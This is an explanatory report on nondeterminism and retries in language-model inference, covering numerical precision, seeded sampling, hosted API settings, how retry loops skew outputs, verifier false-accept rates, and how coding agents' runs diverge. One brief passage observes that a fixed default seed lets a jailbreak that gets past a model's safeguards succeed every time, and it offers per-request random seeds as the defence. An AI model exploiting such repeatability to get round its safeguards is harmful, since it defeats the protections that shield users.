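Switching from a 16-bit format to FP32 makes rounding errors much smaller, though it doesn't change the order of addition. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how far batching moved the gap between the top two token scores. At one step in 1,000, the gap moved by more than 0.375 in BF16 and by more than 0.000055 in FP32, so in FP32 two tokens' scores must be thousands of times closer before batching can swap their order. They estimate that FP32 roughly doubles memory use and computation. FP32 still doesn't guarantee repeatable answers, since a few diverged in Yuan and colleagues' FP32 runs.

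In November 2026, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to reduce the number of near-ties by fine-tuning the model, which adds no cost when the model runs. They trained it to minimise

L = L_CE + λ · max(0, m − g)

where L_CE is the usual penalty for assigning low probability to the correct next token, g is the gap between the model's top two scores, m is the target gap and λ sets the weight of the added term. With m = 1.5 and λ = 1, a gap of 0.5 adds a penalty of 1, while a gap of 2 adds nothing. The added term rewards a clear preference whether or not the preferred token is correct. An earlier version that rewarded a lead for the correct token created more near-ties, because it often pulled a low-ranked token up to just below the leader.

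They set m to twice the shift that batching exceeded at one step in 1,000. The leading token would then stay ahead even if its score fell by that shift and the runner-up's rose by the same amount. This is cautious, because the measured shift already includes the movement of both scores, but it gave the best trade-off in four of the first six models they tried.

On school mathematics problems, using this method instead of ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reduced the number of changed tokens from 197 to 128. It also reduced the share of outputs that diverged between single requests and batches of 32 from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy fell from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining changes occurred at the same typical gap as before, because training had not altered the rounding errors. Training on mathematics did not make programming outputs more repeatable, and all the trained models had about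 half a billion parameters or fewer. Because more than a third of outputs still diverged, the method might reduce a checker's work but can't replace the checker.

### Why sampling needs more than a seed

At temperatures above zero, a repeatable call needs the same random numbers as well as the same scores. SGLang provides both by turning sampling into a search for the highest total. For each token i, it adds random noise to the score:

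zᵢ / T + gᵢ, where gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

Here T is the temperature and uᵢ is a number between 0 and 1. Noise with this formula is called Gumbel noise, and choosing the token with the highest total selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. LMSYS generates the noise with a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns the seed into random-looking numbers, so the same seed gives the same noise regardless of what else is in the batch.

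In the refund dispute, the actions "look up the order", "escalate the case" and "ask a question" had scores of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the seed produces the numbers 0.30, 0.80 and 0.50. The noise is −0.186, 1.500 and 0.367, so the totals are 1.814, 2.500 and 0.367, and the model escalates the case. With another seed, the model might look up the order instead, but each seed gives the same action whenever the scores are the same.

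A seed alone can't ensure this, because a rounding difference between batches can still reverse the order of two nearly equal totals. How the random numbers are generated also matters. If several requests draw from one shared generator, the numbers each receives can depend on the other requests. LMSYS replaced PyTorch's standard sampling function because the function's results were not repeatable under batching.

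SGLang accepts a seed with its deterministic mode on or off, but only the deterministic mode also keeps the scores fixed. That mode uses a default seed of 42, so a program that requests five answers to the same prompt without setting its own seeds should get five copies of one answer.

### What hosted models accept and promise

OpenAI introduced its seed setting for two models in November 2023, according to its *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023). In *Advanced usage*, OpenAI promises only "(mostly) deterministic" outputs if the seed and all other parameters match. The service returns a `system_fingerprint`, a code that changes when OpenAI changes the model's configuration. A new fingerprint can therefore explain a different output, but batching may still cause variation when the fingerprint stays the same.

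Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, which covers OpenAI models on Azure, likewise describes the seed as best-effort. It adds that calls with a higher limit on output length are generally less repeatable.

OpenAI's newer models may not offer even this. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer on OpenAI's forum notes that the company has marked the seed as deprecated in Chat Completions, its older interface, and left it out of Responses, which it recommends for new projects. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra through both in November 2026, but its *Create chat completion* warns that the available parameters differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. Developers therefore can't infer from the general documentation that Astra accepts a seed or a temperature.

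Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that the API version of October 21, 2026 removed temperature, along with top_p and top_k, two related settings that restrict which tokens a model may choose. A request that includes any of them returns an error. Programs on earlier API versions can still change these settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and older models. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the settings out. Anthropic suggests guiding the model through the prompt instead, which can influence the sampled output but can't make it repeatable.

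Anthropic identifies models by names such as `claude-fable-5-2`, some of which include a release date. The name specifies the model that produced an answer, but not the hardware or numerical software it ran on.

An intermediary can hide these changes. OpenRouter forwards requests to many providers, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states that it ignores the three settings for this model instead of returning an error. A program that sets the temperature to zero through OpenRouter will still receive ordinary sampled output, and its developer may not notice.

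Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* includes sample code that sets the temperature to 0.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model. Google Cloud warns that the available parameters may differ between models, so the sample doesn't show that Gemini 4 accepts the same setting. The sample also doesn't guarantee that the output will repeat.

### When an exact repeat is the wrong retry

Whether a program should repeat a call exactly depends on what went wrong. In the refund dispute, suppose the model chooses to look up the order, but the connection drops before its reply arrives. If the call is fully repeatable, resending it with the same seed produces the same lookup, so the network fault doesn't affect the case.

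If the reply arrives but the parser rejects it because the order number is missing, repeating the same call will leave out the number again. If 30% of draws have this fault, each retry with a new seed has a 70% chance of avoiding it. A repeatable system needs to keep the seed after a lost reply and change the seed or the prompt after a rejected output. With greedy decoding, which doesn't use a seed, the program has to change the prompt.

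Using a new seed for each attempt doesn't have to make the run harder to reproduce. A program could use seed 1 for its first attempt, seed 2 for the next and so on, and record which attempt the parser accepted. A developer could then reproduce the whole series, including the failures. If a hosted model has no seed setting, each request gets a new draw. Customers can recover from the missing order number by resending the request, but they can't reproduce the lost lookup.

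Hosted services also produce some failures that repeat exactly. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a program edits earlier messages in a conversation and then sends back reasoning that the model produced after them. Anthropic notes that retrying the same request doesn't clear this error, so the program has to correct the request first.

### The case for and against deterministic inference

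Repeatable output is useful for finding bugs, comparing software versions and auditing decisions. It can also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and the training software raises the probability of the ones that score well. If the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities, the model trains on answers from a slightly different version of itself. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, this mismatch caused scores to collapse partway through training. Training went smoothly when both programs produced bit-identical results, and also when a statistical correction compensated for the mismatch.

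In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that deterministic inference should not be the default goal. In their view, a language model represents a distribution over possible outputs, and one fixed output per prompt hides most of it. For example, a model that solves a problem in 30% of draws may score zero under greedy decoding, while one that solves it in 70% may get full credit. They report that abilities that emerge with scale under repeated sampling can disappear when measured with greedy decoding, and that methods that compare several lines of reasoning lose accuracy when every attempt follows the same one.

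Their safety argument is similar. A single deterministic run will probably miss a dangerous answer that the model produces only rarely. If 1% of draws are dangerous, 200 independent draws have an 87% chance of including at least one, but greedy decoding will produce a dangerous answer only if it is the model's top choice.

These are good arguments against testing a model with one greedy output, but they don't apply to repeatable sampling. A tester can take those 200 draws with 200 different seeds and reproduce any dangerous answer exactly. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from numerical variation, yet their definition of bitwise determinism requires decoding without sampling. SGLang shows that this requirement is unnecessary. LMSYS used it at temperatures above zero for a kind of reinforcement learning that relies on varied answers to each prompt, and two separate training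 runs produced identical curves.

Numerical variation is also a poor source of variety, since it changes the output only at near-ties and the tester can't control it. Joshi and colleagues propose a stable distribution of outputs or stable meaning as alternatives to identical text. For a customer-support agent, consistent treatment of refund requests may well matter more than consistent wording. But removing numerical noise still helps a developer check whether a software update has changed that treatment.

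One of their objections, that determinism makes an attack reliable once someone has found it, does apply to repeatable sampling. If a service uses the same default seed for everyone, a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards once will do so every time. The service can avoid this by choosing a random seed for each request and recording it privately, which still lets its engineers reproduce the output.

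## How retrying selects among outputs

A program that retries a model call keeps the outputs that get through and loses the rest. If an output's length or content affects its chance of getting through, the outputs that reach the user will differ systematically from those the model generates.

Let P(y) be the probability that the model generates output y, and r(y) the probability that y arrives and the program accepts it. If the program draws again after each failure, the output it ends up with is y with probability

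P(y) · r(y) / Σ P(z) · r(z)

where the sum runs over every output z the model could generate. A limit on the number of retries makes it likelier that the program ends up with nothing. It does not change the proportions among the outputs that do get through, because every attempt has the same chances.

### What triggers the retry

A dropped connection or a rate limit usually doesn't depend on the output. In that case r(y) is the same for every output and cancels from the formula. In the refund dispute, if one reply in ten goes missing at random, the replies that arrive contain the support agent's three possible actions in the same proportions as before. Retries may change the action in individual cases, but over many customers they don't change how often each action occurs.

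A timeout or a cap on output tokens favours short outputs. If a model generates 50 tokens per second, a 60-second timeout cuts off every output longer than 3,000 tokens. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are short and always finish in time, while the other 60% contain more reasoning and finish only half the time. Then 57% of the answers the program receives are short. Time in a queue also counts towards the timeout, so the same timeout excludes more long answers when the server is busy.

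Retrying until a parser, test or filter accepts an output can change decisions that the check was not meant to affect. Suppose the parser rejects 30% of the support agent's lookups because they lack an order number. Escalations need no order number, so they always pass. If the program resends the original request at temperature 1 after each rejection, escalations make up a larger share of the accepted actions than of the actions the model generates.

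| Action | Share of draws | Share after the parser |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 66.5% | 58.2% |
| Escalate the case | 24.5% | 30.6% |
| Ask a question | 9.0% | 11.2% |

The parser tests only the format, yet it sends about six more cases in every hundred to a human.

### Retries inside client libraries

Client libraries make some of these retries without any retry code in the application. OpenAI documents that version 3.41.0 of its Python library resends a request up to twice by default after a connection error, a timeout, a rate limit or a server error. Anthropic's *Python SDK* lists the same defaults, and both libraries time out a request after ten minutes. Google's Python library retries up to four times, according to Google Cloud's *Retry strategy*.

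One function call can therefore start three generations, but the application receives at most one of them. In the OpenAI forum thread *API Dashboard Shows More Requests Than Sent via Python SDK*, a developer reports that the logs showed OpenAI had processed one request twice, under two IDs, and generated a response each time. Another user attributed this to the library's automatic retry after a timeout.

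Anthropic warns that if an ordinary request takes longer than the timeout, the client drops the connection and retries without receiving a response. Its library therefore blocks requests with an estimated duration of more than about ten minutes, unless the application streams the output, receiving the text as the model generates it. Setting a custom timeout turns this protection off. Custom timeouts can be much shorter than the default. For example, UC San Diego's sample code for its AI service sets a timeout of 60 seconds and two retries. If a reasoning model usually needs 90 seconds, a client with these settings could abandon two typical answers and deliver an unusually short third one.

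OpenAI's library does not retry once the application is reading a stream, because a retry could duplicate text the application already has. With a sampled model, the new output would probably differ from that text, so the application couldn't simply skip the part it had already received.

Library retries also multiply with the application's own. If the application makes three attempts at a step and the library can send three requests for each, the step can use up to nine requests. Developers who want a record of every attempt can set the library's `max_retries` option to 0 and write the retry loop themselves.

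Neither library retries a request when the answer is bad. They also don't retry invalid requests, and AWS gives the usual reason in its retry guide: "sending the same request again cannot change the outcome". When an application rejects a model's output, sending the same request again often does change the outcome, so applications add their own retries.

### The first accepted output is the best of k

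*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes best-of-N sampling as generating N candidate outputs and selecting one according to a scoring criterion. A program that retries until a check passes does the same, scoring a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, but it generates the candidates one at a time and stops at the first pass.

The first passing candidate is just as likely to be correct as one picked at random from all the passing candidates in a full set of k. The draws are independent and come from the same distribution, so a candidate's place in the sequence is unrelated to its quality. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses this equivalence to prove a formula for the success of repeated sampling. In the paper's simulation, based on real competition programming results, stopping at the first accepted program solved about as many tasks as using the whole budget and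 cost 5–25% less.

With a graded score, each extra candidate can displace the current leader, so the result depends more on how the scorer ranks them as candidates are added. Iyengar compared a graded scorer with pass-or-fail verdicts from language models acting as judges. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, the highest-scoring answer was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% using the judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the highest-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% using a single judge's verdict.

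### What a check lets through

Let p be the probability that a draw is correct, a the probability that the check accepts a correct output, and b the false-accept rate, the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A draw is correct and accepted with probability pa, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)b. The total probability of acceptance is

A = pa + (1 − p)b

and the share of accepted outputs that are correct is pa / A. All k tries fail with probability (1 − A)ᵏ, so the probability that the program accepts something within k tries is

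1 − (1 − A)ᵏ

Multiplying the two gives the probability of delivering a correct answer:

(pa / A) · (1 − (1 − A)ᵏ)

This is Iyengar's formula for a single model. The number of tries appears only in the second factor, so more tries raise the probability that the program delivers an answer, but not the probability that a delivered answer is correct.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the check accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Then 57% of all answers are correct and accepted (pa), 8% are wrong and accepted ((1 − p)b), and the check accepts 65% overall (A).

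| Result | One try | Three tries | Unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer delivered | 57.0% | 83.9% | 87.7% |
| Wrong answer delivered | 8.0% | 11.8% | 12.3% |
| No answer (visible failure) | 35.0% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Accuracy among delivered answers | 87.7% | 87.7% | 87.7% |

A team that monitors only error messages would see failures fall by a factor of eight but miss the rise of almost half in the number of wrong answers. The retries also deliver many more correct answers, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

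Before the check, the odds that an answer is correct are p to 1 − p, here 1.5 to 1. Passing the check multiplies these odds by a / b, here 4.75, which gives about 7.1 to 1, or 87.7%. This multiplication happens once, however many tries the program makes, so a developer has to improve the model or the check to raise the accuracy of delivered answers. Cutting the false-accept rate from 20% to 5% would raise accuracy from 87.7% to 96.6%.

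The same arithmetic applies to a time limit. Let a now be the probability that a correct answer finishes in time, and b the probability that a wrong one does. If p is 0.6, and 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones finish in time, accuracy rises to 66%. If those percentages are swapped, accuracy falls to 54%. Either could happen, because a model that has made a mistake may keep generating text until the limit, but a correct solution to a hard problem may also be long. Developers can find out which applies to their own tasks by running a sample with a generous limit and comparing the lengths of the correct and wrong answers.

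### Hard tasks dominate the retries

The constant 87.7% depends on every task having the same p. If half the tasks are easy (p = 0.9) and half are hard (p = 0.05), the same check accepts 87.5% of draws on easy tasks but only 23.75% on hard ones, so most of the tasks that need a second try are hard.

| Try | Share of attempted tasks that are hard | Accuracy among answers accepted on this try |
|---|---|---|
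| First | 50% | 81% |
| Second | 86% | 49% |
| Third | 97% | 27% |

The model and the check stay the same between tries. On any try, an accepted answer is correct 97.7% of the time if the task is easy and 20% of the time if it is hard. Accuracy falls on later tries because hard tasks make up a larger share of the accepted answers. Of all the answers delivered within three tries, 70% are correct.

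The number of tries is evidence about whether an answer is correct, but programs often discard it. An answer that passed a check on the third try deserves more suspicion than one that passed the same check on the first.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on mathematics problems. They drew up to eight solutions per problem from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and checked only each solution's final answer against a reference. They grouped the problems by how many draws it took to get at least one pass and one fail. Three mathematicians with PhDs then examined 100 passing solutions from each group without knowing which group each solution came from.

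| Draws needed | Accepted solutions that the mathematicians judged wrong |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

With 100 solutions per group, chance could explain the difference between the top two rows, but it is unlikely to explain the rise from 28% to 49%. These solutions all matched the reference answer, so the faults were mainly in the reasoning. Such faults may not matter to someone who needs only the final number, but they would matter a great deal in a proof or a program. Two language models that judged larger samples showed the same trend but rated a much smaller share of solutions as faulty, at most 24% in the hardest group.

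Rao and colleagues also explain how low the acceptance rate can get before it stops being informative. If a check accepts every correct output and 20% of wrong ones, a model that never solves a task will still pass once in five tries on average. One pass in five tries is therefore no evidence that the model can do the task.

### What repeated-sampling experiments found

Researchers have long used repeated draws to get more out of a model. The best-known study is by Brown and colleagues (2024). *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* reports their finding that the fraction of problems with at least one correct answer rises roughly logarithmically with the number of draws. This fraction is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over the problems.

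A high pass@k helps only if something can recognise the correct answer. Iyengar reanalysed samples released by Brown and colleagues, including 10,000 draws for each of 128 mathematics problems. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, pass@k reached 98%, but a majority vote, which chooses the most common answer, was right only about 43% of the time. Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *When More Sampling Hurts* that as the number of draws grows, the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, further draws only make it more certain to win. According to Bay and Yearick, the vote settles after a few dozen draws.

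Pass@k also rises more slowly than it would if every task were equally hard. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was correct on 27% of draws on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten draws would have included a correct one 96% of the time (1 − 0.73¹⁰). The measured rate was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Bay and Yearick prove that, for a given average success rate, any spread in difficulty lowers pass@k, so a developer who extrapolates from the average will overestimate how much retries help.

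In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined what happens when the check is imperfect. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks with a few unit tests each. These tests served as the check, and the researchers used much larger sets of tests to decide whether an accepted program was correct. In one task, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. One solution converted every number to an integer. It passed the original tests because they contained only integers, but it failed the larger set.

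Their central argument follows from the formula above. Suppose 80% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct, and a stronger model writes a correct program 85% of the time on its first draw. Retrying cannot raise the weak model's accuracy above 80%, so it can never match the stronger model. Stroebl and colleagues found that many of the weaker models they tested could not match GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, even with unlimited retries. The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong.

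Iyengar measured b, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, for 17 models on HumanEval. It was higher for stronger models: 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' argument, in which the ceiling depends on the share of accepted programs that are wrong. That share depends on p as well as b. Suppose the weak model is correct 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests accept every correct program. With Iyengar's two values of b, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's.

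One plausible reason for the higher b is that a strong model's mistakes tend to be near misses, which a few simple tests won't catch. A false-accept rate measured with one model may not hold for another, so a team that upgrades its model should measure the rate again, even if the check hasn't changed.

### When to stop trying

If wrong answers are costly, the best number of tries may be small even when tries are free. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c and no answer is worth 0. Another try is then worth making only if

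c < pa / ((1 − p)b)

In the example where every task has p = 0.6, the right-hand side is about 7.1 on every try, so at a cost of 4 the program should keep trying until an output passes. With the mixture of easy and hard tasks, the right-hand side is 4.3 on the first try, 0.97 on the second and 0.37 on the third. At the same cost, the program should make one attempt and, if that fails, give up or hand the task to a person.

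Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in HumanEval, using 200 draws per task. With a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, and with high enough penalties it was zero. The exact numbers apply to old models and short programs. Wrong answers also increased much faster with extra attempts for some models than for others, for reasons Stroebl and colleagues could not explain. But the mechanism requires only an imperfect check and tasks of unequal difficulty, and most applications have both.

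The number of attempts also affects how strict the check should be. A strict check rejects more correct outputs, which matters less if the program can draw again. Iyengar shows this with software agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, where a language model scored each proposed fix. With one attempt per bug, submitting every fix resolved 32.5% of the bugs. Rejecting fixes that scored below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because some rejected fixes were correct and there was no second attempt to replace them. Iyengar's planning method used no check for one attempt, a lenient check for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

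The method, called SPLIT, estimates quantities such as p, a and b from a small set of graded tasks, then picks the combination of models, draws and checks with the highest predicted success. On tasks it had not seen, the best version for each setting came within 0.7 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule Iyengar tried, such as always using the strongest model or always checking as much as possible, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. This is good evidence for measuring a check before deciding how often to retry. However, success here counts a wrong answer as no worse than a missing one, so an application in which wrong answers do more harm would need to include that harm in the calculation.

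### Failures that every draw shares

The formulas treat the draws for a task as independent once p is fixed, but a retry often repeats the circumstances of the original failure. If the refund policy is missing from the support agent's context, it is missing on every draw. A misleading document or an incorrect tool description in the context is likewise present on every draw.

Switching to another model helps less than it would if models failed independently, because they tend to fail on the same problems. On the 128 mathematics problems, Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, a model from a different company. On 38 of the problems, each model succeeded less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two raised success by 1.6 points, compared with the roughly 5 points expected if their failures had been independent. Larger agent systems show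 some of the same overlap. On SWE-bench Verified, 175 submitted systems all failed to resolve the same 26 of the 500 bugs.

Different judges can also make the same mistakes. Iyengar took verdicts from eight language-model judges on wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, and found that a third of the answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Taking more verdicts therefore helped little. Replacing one verdict with the majority of nine, each from a randomly chosen judge, changed the acceptance rates as follows.

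| MATH-500 answers | One verdict | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (a) | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (b) | 50.7% | 53.4% |
| Ratio a / b | 1.84 | 1.79 |

The majority accepted slightly more answers, both correct and wrong. The ratio that determines accuracy fell a little, and overall success barely changed. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the majority accepted 25% fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones, and success rose by 4.8 points with 64 candidates. Adding judges is worthwhile only if they tend to be wrong about different answers, which a developer can test on a few hundred graded examples.

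Infrastructure can also make draws correlated. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. InfoQ (2025) reports that Anthropic traced the problem to three infrastructure bugs, none of them caused by heavy demand. One bug sent some requests to servers meant for very long contexts. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, notes that this routing was "sticky", so a session that had reached the wrong kind of server kept returning to it.

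Sticky routing, which sends a session to the same server each time, removes much of the benefit of a retry. Suppose one server in ten is faulty and never produces a usable answer. If each attempt goes to a random server, all three of a session's first three attempts reach a faulty one only 0.1% of the time. With sticky routing, 10% of sessions fail on every attempt. The bugs also degraded the answers rather than simply causing errors, so a client library's automatic retries would often not have been triggered.

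A more recent bug had a similar effect inside a single program. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) describes a change that Anthropic made to its coding agent, Claude Code, on March 26, 2026. The change was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the program cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. This made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Asking again in the same session sampled a new output from the same damaged context. Starting a new session would have worked better because it changes the context as well as the random numbers.

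## How a retry changes an agent's plan

If a retried model call returns a different action, the agent gets a different observation, and every later call has both in its context. Hydari and Iqbal describe how variation compounds through two nested loops, one that adds each token to the model's context and one that adds each action and observation. One different token can therefore change the rest of a run, even if the agent has already carried out part of its original plan.

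### A plan that changes after two steps

Suppose the support agent learns that a customer's 80-dollar lamp arrived broken, and the shop allows either a replacement or a refund. The model decides on a replacement in its reasoning on the first call. This takes three steps: email the customer a return label, order a new lamp, and tell the customer it is on the way. The agent completes the first two steps. During the third model call, the connection drops before any output arrives. The program retries, and this time the model issues an 80-dollar refund.

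The refund would have made sense in a plan where the agent emails a return label and then refunds the customer. The label fits both plans, but the lamp order fits only the original plan to replace the lamp, and nothing has cancelled it. The customer ends up with both a new lamp and a refund. Every tool call succeeded, so the only error in the logs is the dropped connection.

The retry may not have made this outcome more likely. If the dropped connection was unrelated to the output's content, a model that issues a refund on 5% of third calls will also issue one on 5% of retries with the same context.

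The risk rises if the new call has less context than the lost one did. For example, if the program crashed and rebuilt the context from a log of tool calls, the context would contain a label and an order but not the reasoning that connected them, and the chance of a refund might be 30% instead of 5%. The risk also rises if part of the system has already acted on the lost output, because the new output may contradict that action.

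### How far repeated runs diverge

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much whole runs vary by testing coding agents on the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two scaffolds, the programs that run the agent loop and supply its tools, and ran each combination on the full benchmark ten times at the model's recommended temperature and ten times at zero. The 60,000 resulting trajectories averaged about 31 tool calls each. The table gives the mean percentage of bugs resolved and the standard deviation across each set of ten runs.

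| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |

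The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Many papers report improvements of 2 or 3 points from a single run, which could be luck. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, a researcher needs about nine runs of each agent to detect a 2-point improvement reliably, and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

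Temperature zero did not reduce the variation in any of the six pairs, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's scores by 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other. Devstral-2 scored about the same at both settings. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that DeepSWE-preview benefits from the exploration that sampling allows, but they did not test this explanation separately. Temperature zero was also a larger change for DeepSWE-preview, whose recommended temperature is 1.0, than for Devstral-2, whose recommended temperature is 0.2. A developer who chooses temperature zero to make retries consistent may get a less capable agent whose runs still differ.

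The total scores hide most of the variation, because a bug that an agent fixes only in one run tends to be offset by another that it fixes only in the next. Pass@k and its stricter counterpart pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, show what happens to individual bugs. If an agent fixed a bug in c of m runs, the estimates for that bug are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

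where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a bug fixed in eight of ten runs, any five runs include at least one success, so pass@5 is 100%. But only 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain no failure, so pass^5 is 22%. Averaged over all 500 bugs at the recommended temperatures, two of the agents had the following results.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | Some successes and some failures in five attempts |
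|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 37.4% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 27.1% |

The last column is the difference between pass@5 and pass^5. For more than a quarter of the bugs, the agent succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Devstral-2 with R2E-Gym at temperature zero gained the most from repeated attempts, scoring 24.9 points higher on pass@5 than on pass@1. Repeating a whole run gave this agent many new chances even at that setting, because numerical differences between servers' batches, or changes in what the tools returned, were enough to change its actions.

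Repeated runs diverged almost immediately. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at temperature 1.0 and 56 at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B, it was 9 at temperature 1.0 and 32 at temperature zero. Greedy decoding (temperature zero) delayed the split by only a few dozen tokens, and the trajectories were far longer than that.

One pair of runs shows how such a split can affect the result. The task was to change a part of Django, a web framework, so that programs could loop directly over the pages of a long list. Qwen3-32B attempted it twice at temperature zero, and its reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. From the 94th, one run set out a plan to search for the relevant class, and the other a plan to check Django's source code. The first run then searched a single file, while the second searched the whole directory. The first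 found the right file but inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second examined more of the code, found the right place and completed the task.

The 94th token may not have decided the outcome. The first run had the correct file open and could still have put the code in the right place, so a later choice may have mattered more. The study measured early divergence and varying results over thousands of runs, but it traced the connection between them only in this pair of runs.

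Different paths often lead to the same result. Devstral-2's runs also diverged early, but for about half of the bugs, all five attempts succeeded. For those bugs, a retry that takes a different path does little harm, as long as it starts from a clean copy of the code.

Scores vary more between attempts on longer office tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) tested agents on 106 tasks in 23 web applications for work such as accounting and human resources. Most tasks took more than 100 steps, and each run began with every application in the same initial state. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted one staff-grievance task three times and earned 0, 6 and 19 of 28 points. On an expense-claim task, Qwen 3.6 Plus earned 80%, 70% and 10% of the points, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro earned 10% every time. Across four models, taking the best of three attempts instead of a single attempt raised the average score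 by about 8 points.

Shi and colleagues attribute the swings to "bifurcation" points, such as the choice of which application to open first or whether to keep trying a form that isn't working. An agent that spends 50 steps on an unproductive approach may run out of steps before it can finish. They rule out the environment as a cause because every run began from the same data. But the environment may still have contributed, since web pages can load at different speeds, and they also mention delays in background processing. The individual tasks are illustrations with three runs each, from models released in the first half of 2026, so they show how far apart two runs can end up but not how often this happens.

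### Retrying a call, a step or the whole run

A program can retry only the model call, the step (the call and the tool action it leads to), or the whole run. In the broken lamp example, these choices leave the agent with different information about what it has already done.

| What the program retries | What the agent still knows | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The third model call | It sent a label and ordered a lamp | The new output may not fit the first two steps |
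| The third step | It sent a label and ordered a lamp | The tool may already have acted |
| The whole run | Only the customer's original request | The agent may order a second lamp or add a refund |

Retrying only the call disrupts the agent's plan least, because the output was lost before anything used it and the context still records both completed steps. Retrying a whole step is safe if the tool never received the first request. If it did, the agent may repeat the action or take a conflicting one, depending on what the model generates the second time.

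Restarting the run erases the agent's record of the label and the lamp, but both still exist. The new run may find them if it looks up the customer's recent orders, but nothing ensures that it will. Benchmarks avoid this problem by resetting the environment, so the pass@5 figures above describe retries that start from an untouched copy of the code. A coding agent's operator can often do the same by deleting the modified copy and making another, but a shop can't undo an email it has already sent.

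Restarting also costs more. Suppose a task takes n model calls, and each call gets through with probability p, independently of what the model generates. A program that retries only the failed calls needs n / p calls on average. A program that restarts from the beginning after every failure needs

(1 − pⁿ) / (pⁿ(1 − p))

If a task takes 100 calls and each call has a 1% chance of failing, an agent makes 101 calls on average when it retries only the failed call, and 173 when it starts the task over after each failure. At a 5% failure rate, the averages are 105 and about 3,360, because starting over requires 100 successes in a row, which is then very rare.

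Restarting an agent after a failed call raises the share of completed runs that follow short plans, because long plans are more likely to be interrupted. If 1% of calls fail, a 50-call plan has a 61% chance of finishing without interruption, and a 150-call plan has a 22% chance. If the model begins each plan equally often and the program restarts after every failure, 73% of completed runs will follow the shorter plan. Retrying only the failed call keeps that share at 50%. The shorter plan may be just as good, or it may be shorter because it leaves out checks.

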